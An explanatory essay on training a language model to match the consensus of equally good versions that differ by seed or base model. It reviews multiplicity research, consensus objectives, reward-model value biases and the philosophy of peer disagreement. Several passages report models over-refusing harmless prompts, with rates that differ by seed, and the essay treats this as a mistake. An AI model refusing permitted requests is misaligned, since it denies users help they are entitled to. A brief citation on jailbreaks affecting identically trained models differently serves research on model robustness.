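# Training a single model to match what its plausible alternative versions would have done

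## What does it mean to train a model to match its alternative versions?

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its output fits a large body of text and, later, a smaller set of examples of how it should behave. A random number generator picks some of the starting weights and shuffles the order of the examples, and a single number, the seed, determines the generator's output. Repeating the same training with a different seed produces a second model that usually scores about the same on the developers' tests but answers some requests differently. One proposed remedy is to train the model that people will use towards the combined answer of the models that could just as easily have taken its place.

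Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her word a small lie that will persuade her father, whose eyesight is failing, to stop driving. A model trained with one random seed writes the message. Another, trained on the same data with a different seed, declines and suggests an honest talk. This example is invented, but measured cases are similar. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports on a model that, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset), refused 23.5 percent of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. Two more runs of the same fine-tuning recipe with other seeds produced models that refused 9.2 and 11.0 percent. So for at least one prompt in seven, the model from the first run refused and the model from the second answered.

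Those prompts are harmless by design, so refusing them is a mistake. The lie to the father is harder because it is a value-laden input, meaning a request whose answer depends on weighing values (here, honesty against safety) as well as on facts and logic.

### Versions, and the older vocabulary

A version here is a model that the same developers could as easily have trained and released, differing in seed, data order, base model or some other choice they made without a decisive reason. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of research on equally good models, sorts developers' choices by motive. Developers make intentional choices knowing the effect, conventional choices out of habit or convenience, and arbitrary choices, such as the seed, without knowing the effect until training is over. Most real choices mix the three. Conventional and arbitrary choices produce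 versions. If a developer intentionally adds a training step because it makes the model more cautious, the model without that step is a different product rather than a version.

The base model, the pretrained network on which developers build, is an important borderline case. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, achievement and control), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (roughly, warmth and ties to others), even with identical preference data and fine-tuning. A developer who chose Llama for convenience would therefore also have introduced a bias toward agency.

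Some differences fall outside the definition. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) describes how rewording a prompt can change individual outputs while overall performance stays similar, but the model itself is the same. Rival products are also not versions of one another. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, agreed pairwise on 63 to 77 percent of the moral scenarios, but no single developer could just as easily have released any one of the four.

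The version population is the set of versions whose answers count, and the weight each one gets. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a more abstract form, as a probability distribution over models from which each training run is one draw.

Older terms describe much of this idea. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime, and researchers now call the set of all such models the Rashomon set. Breiman had trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Nobody can list every member of the Rashomon set for a large network, so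 Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, sampled it. They fine-tuned a classifier of toxic text 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 models whose error was close enough to that of a published reference model.

Breiman worried mainly about explanations, because each of his 32 networks gave a different picture of the data. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied predictions instead. Their paper, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, uses "predictive multiplicity" to mean that equally accurate models give conflicting answers to the same input, and it proves a limit on how often this can happen. If a baseline classifier is wrong on 5 percent of cases and a competitor's error rate may be up to one percentage point higher, the two can conflict on at most 11 percent of cases, which is twice the baseline's error plus the tolerance.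 The limit exists because both models have to match the same correct labels in most cases. That reasoning doesn't apply where people have not settled on a correct label, as with the father's driving, and I know of no comparable limit there.

Engineers who replace models in running services call the same phenomenon churn, and measure it as the share of answers that change when a model is retrained or replaced. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier with 91 percent accuracy replacing one with 90 percent. Churn can be as low as 1 percent, if the new model only corrects old errors, or as high as 19 percent, if the two models make entirely different errors. Eaton and colleagues treat multiplicity, the Rashomon effect and churn as names for one phenomenon, although people worry about churn because it breaks the systems built around a model,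 and about multiplicity because it makes a decision about a person depend on which model happened to be trained.

### What the objective asks for

Training towards the versions needs a target. On any input, each version has an answer distribution, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the distributions of n versions, w₁, …, wₙ for their weights, which add up to 1, and q for the distribution of the model in training. The objective is to choose q so that the expected distance to a version drawn from the population,

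w₁·d(p₁, q) + … + wₙ·d(pₙ, q),

is as small as possible, averaged over inputs. The best q on a given input is the consensus target. Everything then hangs on d, the measure of distance, because different measures have different best answers.

The usual measure of mismatch in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) adds up p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)) over all answers y, and it grows when q gives little probability to answers that p makes likely. If pᵢ is the distribution of version i and q is that of the trained model, the weighted average of KL(pᵢ‖q) over the versions splits into two parts. One contains only the pᵢ, so training cannot change it. The other is −Σ m(y)·log q(y), where m is the weighted mean of the versions' distributions. This part is smallest when q equals m, so the training target is the mean distribution. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues state this result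 in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026), where they review ways to combine models.

Squared error is also minimized when q equals m, the mean of the pᵢ. The average of (pᵢ − q)² is the variance of the pᵢ plus (m − q)², and only the second term depends on q.

Another way to measure distance is to count mismatches. The model must commit to one answer, and its distance from each version is 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they match. The answer with the fewest mismatches is the one given by the most versions, so the target is the majority vote when there are two possible answers and the most frequent answer when there are more. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) covers all these cases with one rule, in which the choice of loss determines how to combine the models.

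Suppose there are ten equally weighted versions, and seven always permit the request about the father while three always refuse it. The target under KL divergence or squared error is a model that permits with probability 0.7 and refuses with probability 0.3, while the target under the mismatch count is one that always permits.

The 70/30 model is an odd sort of consensus, because sampling an answer from it has the same odds as picking one of the ten versions at random and asking it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that averaging distributions is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen member decides. The 70/30 model contradicts a randomly drawn version 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), exactly as often as a model picked at random would. A model that always permits does so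 30 percent of the time. Training toward the mean does mean that the random choice is made separately for each user, rather than once in training for all of them.

The finished model's behavior therefore depends heavily on how the developers draw answers from it. If they set it to always give its most likely answer, the 70/30 model always permits, and the mean and the vote give the same result. They can still differ when versions are unsure, because the mean reflects how strongly each version leans, while the vote counts only which way it leans. Suppose six versions permit with probability 0.55 and four with probability 0.05. The vote is six to four for permitting, but the mean probability of permitting is only 0.35, so a model trained on the mean and set to give its most likely answer refuses.

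Reversing the KL divergence to KL(q‖pᵢ) makes the target the geometric mean of the versions' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. As Razafindralambo and colleagues note, an answer then gets zero probability if even one version gives it zero. If seven versions are certain to permit and three are certain to refuse, the geometric mean is zero for both answers, so no target exists. Language models are never that certain. If each of the ten puts 99 percent on its preferred answer, the geometric target permits with probability 0.86, which is between the mean and the vote.

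Razafindralambo and colleagues also prove that the arithmetic and geometric means each give the correct answer a log-probability at least as high as the versions do on average. This holds whichever answer is correct, so it applies to a moral question too, for anyone who thinks the question has a correct answer. The theorem does not cover the vote. If refusing was right, the seven-to-three vote gives the correct answer zero probability.

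Applying this to a chatbot raises two difficulties. First, the derivations assume a fixed list of outcomes, such as class labels or the next word fragment in a text. A reply to the daughter runs to several paragraphs, so someone has to decide which replies count as "permit" before counting votes. A reply that declines to help with the lie but drafts an honest letter could be counted either way. Second, someone has to choose which versions are in the population. If ten versions built on another base model are added and all of them refuse, the vote changes from seven to three for permitting to thirteen to seven for refusing, even though none of the original versions has changed its answer.

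Three kinds of method train a model toward a consensus target. Distilling an ensemble means training several versions, combining their answers, and training a single student model to reproduce the combination. Self-ensembling avoids separate runs by using variants that arise within one run, such as earlier weights, averaged weights, or copies with randomly chosen units switched off (dropout masks). An agreement penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when two models, or two passes of one model, answer differently. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that two models disagree less the more training they share before they branch, so the variants used in self-ensembling probably differ less than independent versions would.

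### Versions and people

Developers already train models towards the majority verdict of several human raters who judge the same answer. A consensus target can be calculated in the same way, but the votes come from versions of the model. The raters' majority can be taken to reflect what those people think, while a consensus of versions can show only that the answer does not depend on the seed or on whatever else varies across the population.

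Disagreement among model versions doesn't always match disagreement among people. Gomez and colleagues found that their reseeded classifiers often disagreed about texts on which human annotators were unanimous. The reverse could also happen. Suppose 55 percent of raters would permit the lie to the father, and the developers train on the majority verdict. All ten versions may then permit it, even though the people who supplied the data were almost evenly split.

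Versions also share their mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a model's avoidable error into a visible part, which appears as disagreement within an ensemble and is removed by averaging, and an invisible part that remains, including the errors all members have in common. Their measurements concern next-word prediction. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases, which are closer to judgement. When language models were fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds, their bias scores varied from seed to seed, and averaging across seeds removed this noise and revealed a stable pattern of bias.

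It is less clear how far the views that the versions share are from human opinion. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found markedly similar moral profiles across the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families, roughly in line with the morality prevalent in Western, educated, rich and democratic countries. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), working from a small sample, found systematic differences between providers and a distance from the average American respondent that grew as models became larger and more capable. The findings conflict on how alike the models are, but in either case a developer who wants a model to answer as the public would has to survey the public, because polling more versions only gives a more precise measure of what the versions have in common.

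## How often do equally good versions disagree on value-laden inputs?

Disagreement between versions is easiest to count when training takes little compute and every case has a correct answer, as with medical images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers on abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They took networks that already recognised everyday photographs, replaced the last layer with one that had random weights, and retrained the whole network on the medical images. They did this 50 times for each combination of image type and network design, changing only the last layer's starting weights.

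Confidence intervals for accuracy, the usual standard for judging whether models are equally good, separated only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment from the best in their group of 50. That standard is lenient when there are few test images. The ultrasound data had 78 images for validation and 156 for testing, and accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points within one group without the difference counting as significant. A stricter test, which compares two models case by case, separated many more.

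The share of cases on which at least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2 percent for blood cells to 50 percent for breast ultrasounds. This share tends to rise with the number of models, because each added model is another chance for disagreement. Two models drawn at random from the same groups disagreed on only 0.4 percent of the blood cells and 10.6 percent of the ultrasounds. A patient's diagnosis comes from a single model, so the pairwise rate better estimates the chance that a retrained model would have given her a different one.

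These rates track accuracy. For classifiers whose confidence matches how often they are right, two reseeded models disagree about as often as a single model errs. The ultrasound models, with an average error rate of 11.5 percent, fit this rule well. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network, accuracy on the ultrasounds rose from 84.7 to 89.1 percent and their index of agreement rose by 12.8 points. On the X-rays, where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement barely changed. So a developer of diagnostic software can reduce arbitrary answers by making the software more accurate. We cannot infer from the medical results how often versions would split on the lie to the father, because that question has no agreed answer.

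Lockfisch and colleagues also built ensembles of two, five and ten models that answer only when every member agrees and otherwise leave the case to a doctor. In most groups this made answers more stable, because requiring unanimity filters out much of what is peculiar to one member. On the retinal scans, for one network design, the share of answers that a second predictor of the same kind would repeat rose from 94.6 percent for single models to 96.2 percent for ensembles of ten. The ensembles gave fewer answers, but a larger share of them were correct. The exception was the breast ultrasounds, where the share of repeated answers fell for two of the four designs, in one case from 90.0 to 87.9 percent. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because a case on which the second ensemble abstains cannot count as a match.

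On some chest X-rays the models consistently gave the same wrong diagnosis, so an ensemble of such models could not use disagreement to detect these errors.

Content moderation involves values more directly, because whether a remark is toxic depends partly on who is asked. The reseeded toxicity classifiers of Gomez and colleagues, described earlier, disagreed with each other even on texts where human annotators agreed, but they are an older kind of model that only sorts texts into toxic and non-toxic. There is more recent evidence on reward models, from which chatbots partly learn what to say.

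### Identical preference data, different values

One developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest.

To test how general the contrast is, Christian put 54 wordings of the question, half of them asking for the worst thing instead of the best, to ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. It measured how highly each model ranked 263 words that psychologists had coded as expressing agency or communion. The two families differed by a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43 (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread around them). This is a medium effect, and two bell curves that far apart still overlap by more than 80 percent.

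The contrast is sharper at the top of the ranking, which matters more because training pushes a chatbot towards the answers with the highest scores. In the Gemma-based models, the ten best-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, but by a smaller margin, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. On a second dictionary, of five moral concerns, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher, at least when the question asked for the best thing.

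The ten public models also differ in size, developer and training method, so Christian trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs (each a prompt with a better and a worse answer), the gap between the two narrowed over about the first third of training and then persisted. On another dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, the gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together. The same amount did not close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen, which leans towards communion even more than Gemma does. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs were also still far apart, although their training included a term that protects the base model's abilities and may have protected its leanings too.

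The contrast already appears before any reward training, in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models give to these words. Christian also compared chat-ready models from the two families in 21 pairings of different sizes. In every pairing Llama leaned towards "Freedom" relative to Gemma, and the gap generally grew with size. The experiment's main weakness is that it used fixed seeds, so it doesn't show how much two reward models on the same base would differ by chance. One-word answers are also very different from advice to a worried daughter.

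*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) studies chance drift. It describes ten reward models with identical data and settings that give widely different scores to the same answer, in one example a plain factual account of who created Superman. However, the ten models share a base and differ only in their final scoring layer. Banerjee and colleagues trained one model on a Gemma base, froze the base, and trained ten scoring layers on top of it, each with 2,048 weights.

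Even so, the scores varied widely. On each of four benchmark sets (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), the median variance of the ten scores for a good answer was above 3.81, a standard deviation of about 2. On the scale that reward models usually use, a lead of 2 points means 88 percent confidence that one answer is better than another. The gap between the better and the worse answer also varied from layer to layer. This matters because training compares answers with each other, whereas a layer that scored everything 2 points higher would do no harm.

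I would not read too much into the size of this spread. Training a single scoring layer on a frozen base is a simple enough problem that, with the usual training loss, ten layers trained to completion should rank answers almost identically. Banerjee and colleagues stopped after half a pass through the data, so some of the spread probably comes from unfinished training. They also measured differences in scores, not how often two layers would prefer opposite answers.

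Disagreement among the layers also affected the models trained on their scores. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times, using the ten layers' average score as the reward. In 29 percent of the runs, the trained model scored lower than the starting model on a larger reward model. When they kept GPT-2 closer to its starting point wherever the layers disagreed, that figure fell to 5 percent, and the average score did not change significantly.

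### Models that share a specification

Some developers write a document, called a model specification, that describes how their models should handle conflicts between values. If the document settled every conflict, models trained on it would answer alike. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts that specifications don't settle.

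The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs from it and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift gadgets, with no moral lesson. Twelve models answered, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, then wrote a scale for each value in each request and used it to score every reply. The scales ran from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

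Over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000, nearly a quarter of the total, produced wide divergence across most models. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues designed every request to force a conflict and then rewrote many of them to push harder in one direction.

The five OpenAI models are closer to being versions of one another than rival companies' models are, because OpenAI trains them all to follow one published specification. Zhang and colleagues counted scenarios where the standard deviation of these five models' scores was at least 1.5, which requires two models to be at least 3 points apart. After removing near-duplicates, they had 26,295 scenarios. The five models still differ in size, generation and training method (GPT-4.1 mini is a cut-down model, while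 o3 reasons at length before it answers), so the count cannot isolate the effect of a seed.

A specification still leaves room for different answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused, and both kinds of reply complied with the specification. The rules are also open to interpretation. When three language models judged whether replies complied, each pair agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues treat such splits mainly as a sign that the specification needs revising. Until then, some other feature of training determines which of the permitted answers users get, and the developers may never have chosen that feature for this effect.

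None of these experiments trains a full-size chatbot from different random seeds and tests the resulting versions on the value-laden requests that people actually send, so how often they would disagree is still unknown. There is better evidence on where disagreement comes from.

### Four sources of variation

Two answers to the same dilemma can differ because of the base model, the pretraining run, the seed used in post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained network into an assistant), or noise from the wording of the prompt and the random choice of words in the reply. Noise is the easiest to measure because it can be measured with a single model.

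*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports how four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed when the same model judged the same conflict again. The last three rows come from 100 of the posts.

| What changed | Least affected model | Most affected model | Average of four |
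|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 3.9 (GPT-4.1) | 13.4 (DeepSeek) | 8.3 |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.1 (Claude 3.7) | 8.2 (DeepSeek) | 7.5 |
| A short remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.0 (Qwen 2.5) | 12.1 (GPT-4.1) | 10.8 |
| The point of view of the story | 17.2 (GPT-4.1) | 30.2 (Qwen 2.5) | 24.3 |
| Explanation before verdict | 13.0 (Claude 3.7) | 30.0 (Qwen 2.5) | 22.8 |
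| Instructions moved to the system message | 11.0 (Claude 3.7) | 39.0 (GPT-4.1) | 22.5 |
| No request for a verdict, only the story | 47.0 (GPT-4.1) | 69.0 (Qwen 2.5) | 55.0 |

Two models disagreed on 29 percent of the posts on average, so retelling a story from another point of view changed nearly as many verdicts as switching to another company's model. Consistency across repeated runs was also a poor guide to consistency in general. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models across identical runs, yet 39 percent of its verdicts changed when the same instructions moved from the user's message to the system message, where developers put their standing instructions.

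The 55 percent in the last row needs some caution, because another language model turned the free-form advice into verdicts, and two human annotators doing the same task agreed on only 66 percent of the replies. The direction of the change is clearer. Models blamed the person telling the story in 38 percent of cases when they had to name a culprit, compared with 9 percent without that instruction.

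Verdicts changed most often in close cases. When the wording of the post changed, verdicts that nobody or everybody was at fault flipped about half the time, while verdicts that blamed the other person flipped 9 percent of the time. Developers would most want a consensus in close cases, which is also where noise most distorts a count of versions.

Irrelevant text can also change a model's moral judgement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, mild stories, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell for example, before moral scenarios. In dilemmas with no clearly right answer, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered one small Llama model's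 probability of choosing the right action by 30 points. Most of that drop came from adding any text at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tests whether a model's cognitive biases depend more on its base model or on its post-training data. The experiment combined two base models, OLMo and T5, with two instruction datasets and trained each of the four combinations with three seeds. It then scored the twelve models on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base had more similar bias profiles than models with the same instruction data. On an index of how cleanly groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping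 0.01. Even 0.10 is a weak separation. Extending the result to moral leanings is also an inference, because cognitive biases are departures from a known standard of rationality.

OLMo and T5 differ in design and data as well as in the chance variation of a single pretraining run. Measuring the effect of chance alone requires pretraining the same model more than once. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used an existing collection of models pretrained with five random seeds at each of several sizes. They measured the KL divergence between the models' predictions of the next word. Early in training, the predictions became more similar because all the models were learning how common each word is. The predictions then diverged sharply as the models began to use context, even though all the models were still improving.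 After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The models' predictions diverged most on rare words and on content words such as nouns and adjectives, which include much moral vocabulary. But predicting a word differs from giving a verdict, and the largest of these models had 410 million weights, far fewer than a current chatbot.

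In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models and found that the pretraining run affects which requests a model refuses far more than the post-training seed does. The post-training seed can still have a visible effect. One of the three reseeded fine-tuning runs described earlier refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as either of the others.

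How these sources compare in the largest models is uncertain. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converged faster, while Christian found that the contrast between Llama and Gemma grew with model size. If both trends continue, the choice of base model will account for more of the disagreement in large chatbots, and chance differences between pretraining runs will account for less.

### Who gets a vote

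Adding versions built on another base model can reverse a consensus target, as the earlier vote on the lie to the father showed, and so can the choice of pretraining runs. Suppose a developer facing the same request has pretrained one model three times. With run A, 95 percent of post-training seeds give a model that writes the message. With run B it is 10 percent, and with run C 20 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

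If the population contains only versions built on run A, a very large majority write the message. If it covers all three runs with equal weight, only 42 percent write it, and the majority refuse. If the developer has ten versions from run A and one each from runs B and C, and counts every version once, about 82 percent are expected to write it, so the target is again to write the message.

A little algebra shows what the narrow population misses. Let pᵣ be the share of versions from run r that write the message, and let p be the average of those shares over the runs. Then

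p(1 − p) = average of pᵣ(1 − pᵣ) + variance of pᵣ.

The left side is the total variation in the answer. On the right, the average is the variation among post-training seeds within a pretraining run, and the variance is the variation between runs. Here, 0.243 = 0.099 + 0.144, so more than half of the variation lies between runs. Doubling a term of the form p(1 − p) gives the chance that two randomly drawn versions disagree. It is 49 percent in the whole population but under 10 percent within run A. A developer who reseeds only the post-training of run A would conclude that versions nearly always agree on this request, and training more versions the same way would only make that conclusion look better supported.

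In the small models, random variation in pretraining affected refusals more than random variation in post-training did. But repeating pretraining is so expensive that a developer can most easily afford to repeat only the post-training. The resulting population of models leaves out the variation from pretraining.

Including other base models also requires choosing which ones to use and how to weight them. A population split evenly between Llama and Gemma would pull a reward model towards a balance of agency and communion. Adding Qwen with equal weight would shift the target towards communion, because two of the three bases would then lean that way, even though no one has collected new evidence about what people value.

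Noise from prompts and sampling should be treated separately from disagreement between versions, because rewording a question does not create a new version. If each version answers only once, some of the apparent disagreement between versions is inconsistency within each one. In the Reddit experiment, identical reruns disagreed on 4 to 13 percent of posts, so a similar rate of disagreement between two versions could come from sampling alone. Asking each version many times, in several wordings, and averaging its answers before combining the versions addresses this problem.

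Averaging the versions' answers doesn't settle which form of question to use. The same versions may reach a consensus that blames the person telling the story if they must name a culprit, and may reach one that doesn't if they can give advice freely. A developer whose users mostly ask for advice should therefore collect the votes from free-form replies, even though they are harder to count.

How much weight to give each version remains a matter of judgement. Few developers could say how close they came to building on Gemma instead of Llama, and the definition of a version does not include a way to convert that closeness into a numerical weight.

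## Should a model give up a judgement because other versions would have judged differently?

Suppose a developer has decided which versions count, and finds that seven out of ten would write the daughter's message and three would refuse. Training towards the majority would stop the response she gets from depending on the random seed. Whether that justifies overruling the three depends on what is wrong with letting the seed determine the response. The usual objection is that this makes the response arbitrary, but "arbitrary" can mean at least three things.

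### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

A decision can be arbitrary because it depends on chance. A version's refusal is arbitrary in this sense if another random seed would have produced a version that writes the message. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects this kind of arbitrariness with the legal kind, which bears on due process (the requirement that authorities follow fair procedures).

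A decision can also be arbitrary because no reason supports it. This is a different fault from depending on chance, because an answer that depends on chance can still have good reasons. One of the three refusing versions might do so because the father would stop trusting his daughter if he found out. The risk that he will run somebody over supports the other seven versions' answer.

On the third meaning, a decision is arbitrary if it does not serve the decision-maker's purpose. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, take this definition from Creel and Hellman and conclude that a model from the Rashomon set cannot be arbitrary, because it serves the purpose about as well as any known alternative. The test applies to a model's whole record, so a lender's model that turns away one reliable borrower is not arbitrary if no other available model would do better overall.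 Jain and colleagues add that relying on a single model may still be unfair for other reasons, such as its use by many institutions.

The conclusion is less secure for a chatbot. Jain and colleagues observe that models with similar scores in training may differ in how useful they are once people rely on them. A developer's tests may not measure the quality of moral advice, so one of the ten versions could be serving the developer's purpose badly without anyone noticing. If tests showed that an ensemble did better than any single version at an acceptable cost, continuing to release single versions would be arbitrary in this third sense. Such tests exist for medical images but not for the question of the father's driving, so the developer's purpose gives no reason to prefer the majority's answer to the minority's there.

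### Oxford, Harvard and the seed

Philosophers have discussed a human form of this problem. In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on the facts. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. In "Paradoxes of Conviction", Cohen found it disturbing that he held his view because he had gone to Oxford. But nearly every belief has a cause like this, and he was reluctant to conclude that most careful people are irrational.

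*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that helped produce the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. A model's random seed is a clearer example than the university a person attended, because one university might have had better teachers than another.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people who learn that their upbringing influenced a belief could keep it if they had good reasons for it, and count their upbringing as luck. Vavova answers with a thought experiment. Researchers use hidden images to prime half of a group of volunteers to misread data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and then show the data to the whole group. Afterwards they tell everyone about the priming, but not who was primed. A volunteer cannot reasonably reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it does, so luckily they didn't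 prime me." She has a 50 percent chance of having misread the data, and she cannot use the disputed conclusion to show that she read it correctly.

Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. Lacking independent proof of one's own reliability is not such a reason, since nobody could supply that proof for all their beliefs at once. If there is a fact of the matter about Cohen's distinction, the rule implies that he should be less confident in his view of it. He regarded the two schools as equally good, and their graduates contradict each other, so he has reason to think that the error could be his. He could keep his confidence if he had separate evidence against Harvard, for instance that its professors were so charismatic that students followed them uncritically.

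The ten versions resemble the two schools. They did equally well on the developer's tests, so there is no independent reason to prefer any of them. If the daughter's question has a right answer, either three or seven of the versions are wrong, and a version released at random has at most a 70 percent chance of being right. That is a reason to be less confident in every version's answer, including the majority's. Switching to the majority's answer requires the further premise that majorities of versions tend to be right on such questions.

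White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that any worry raised by irrelevant influences on a belief comes from other evidence, such as disagreement. Seeds seem to support him. Every model has one, and learning that it was 17 rather than 42 is no evidence about whether the model gives good advice, though learning that other seeds lead to the opposite advice is. But Vavova objects that a belief can be suspect even if nobody disagrees, as when a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. Ten versions trained on the same skewed examples would be in a similar position, and their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

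These arguments are about beliefs, but a version's answer to the daughter also depends on how much weight it gives honesty. Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, extends the debate to desires, emotions and concepts. Schechter argues that learning where an attitude came from undermines it by giving us reason to think that nothing satisfactorily explains how the attitude could be fitting. Suppose all ten versions give honesty great weight. Their training examples, written by thoughtful people, might explain that in a way that supports it. The part of a version's leaning that varies with the seed has no such explanation. But this doesn't tell the developer whether to move the model towards the strict versions or the lenient ones, because the seed influenced both.

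The question may also have more than one reasonable answer. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. If they are right, versions can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Vavova points out that people can still violate their own standards. A version does this if it refuses to help deceive a father but helps deceive a mother in the same situation, and the developer can discover this without consulting any other version.

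A model also has options between keeping a judgement unchanged and dropping it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which an irrelevant influence on a belief justifies worry but not giving up the belief. In such a case, a model could keep its answer and tell the daughter that it is a close call.

### A dissenter with a better argument

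*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) considers two friends who study the same crime statistics and disagree about whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. Each regards the other as an equally good judge of such matters. Elga argues that each should give both assessments equal weight. Otherwise, one of them could conclude that she is the better judge just by noting their disagreements and assuming that her friend made most of the mistakes.

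This "equal weight view" seems to have serious drawbacks. People might have to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question, though Elga thinks the view can avoid this. And a person with 99 equally able peers would have to treat her own careful thinking as one hundredth of the evidence. These drawbacks matter less in training, because a developer choosing among ten versions has no earlier verdict of its own to defend and no reason to favour one version as a person might favour herself.

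The argument is weakest where it relies on the number of peers. Elga notes that when there are many, it matters how independently they reached their conclusions. Ten versions fine-tuned from one pretraining run share most of what shaped them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who thought separately.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it makes the distribution of opinion the only thing that matters. He holds that the original evidence also counts, so a person who assessed it correctly is in a better position than an equally able peer who did not. The same objection applies to a consensus target, because the developer calculates it from the versions' answers and ignores their reasoning. For example, one of the three refusing versions might point out that a driving assessment arranged by the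 father's doctor would make the lie unnecessary, but its answer would still count as just one refusal in the seven-to-three split.

An argument can be evidence about the father whichever seed led to it, though the seed itself is not evidence. Elga's account of advisers who lack information suggests how to weigh such an argument. When a weather forecaster doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability of rain she would give if she knew. If P′ is her probability function, H is the claim that it will rain and X is your extra information, your probability should be P′(H given X) rather than P′(H).

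A developer could apply this by showing the other versions the dissenter's argument before counting their answers. If five of the seven then change their answers, the consensus becomes eight to two for refusing. But Elga was writing about people, and the Reddit experiment showed that language models are easy to sway. So the developer would also have to show the versions an equally well-written case for the lie and check that their new answers hold.

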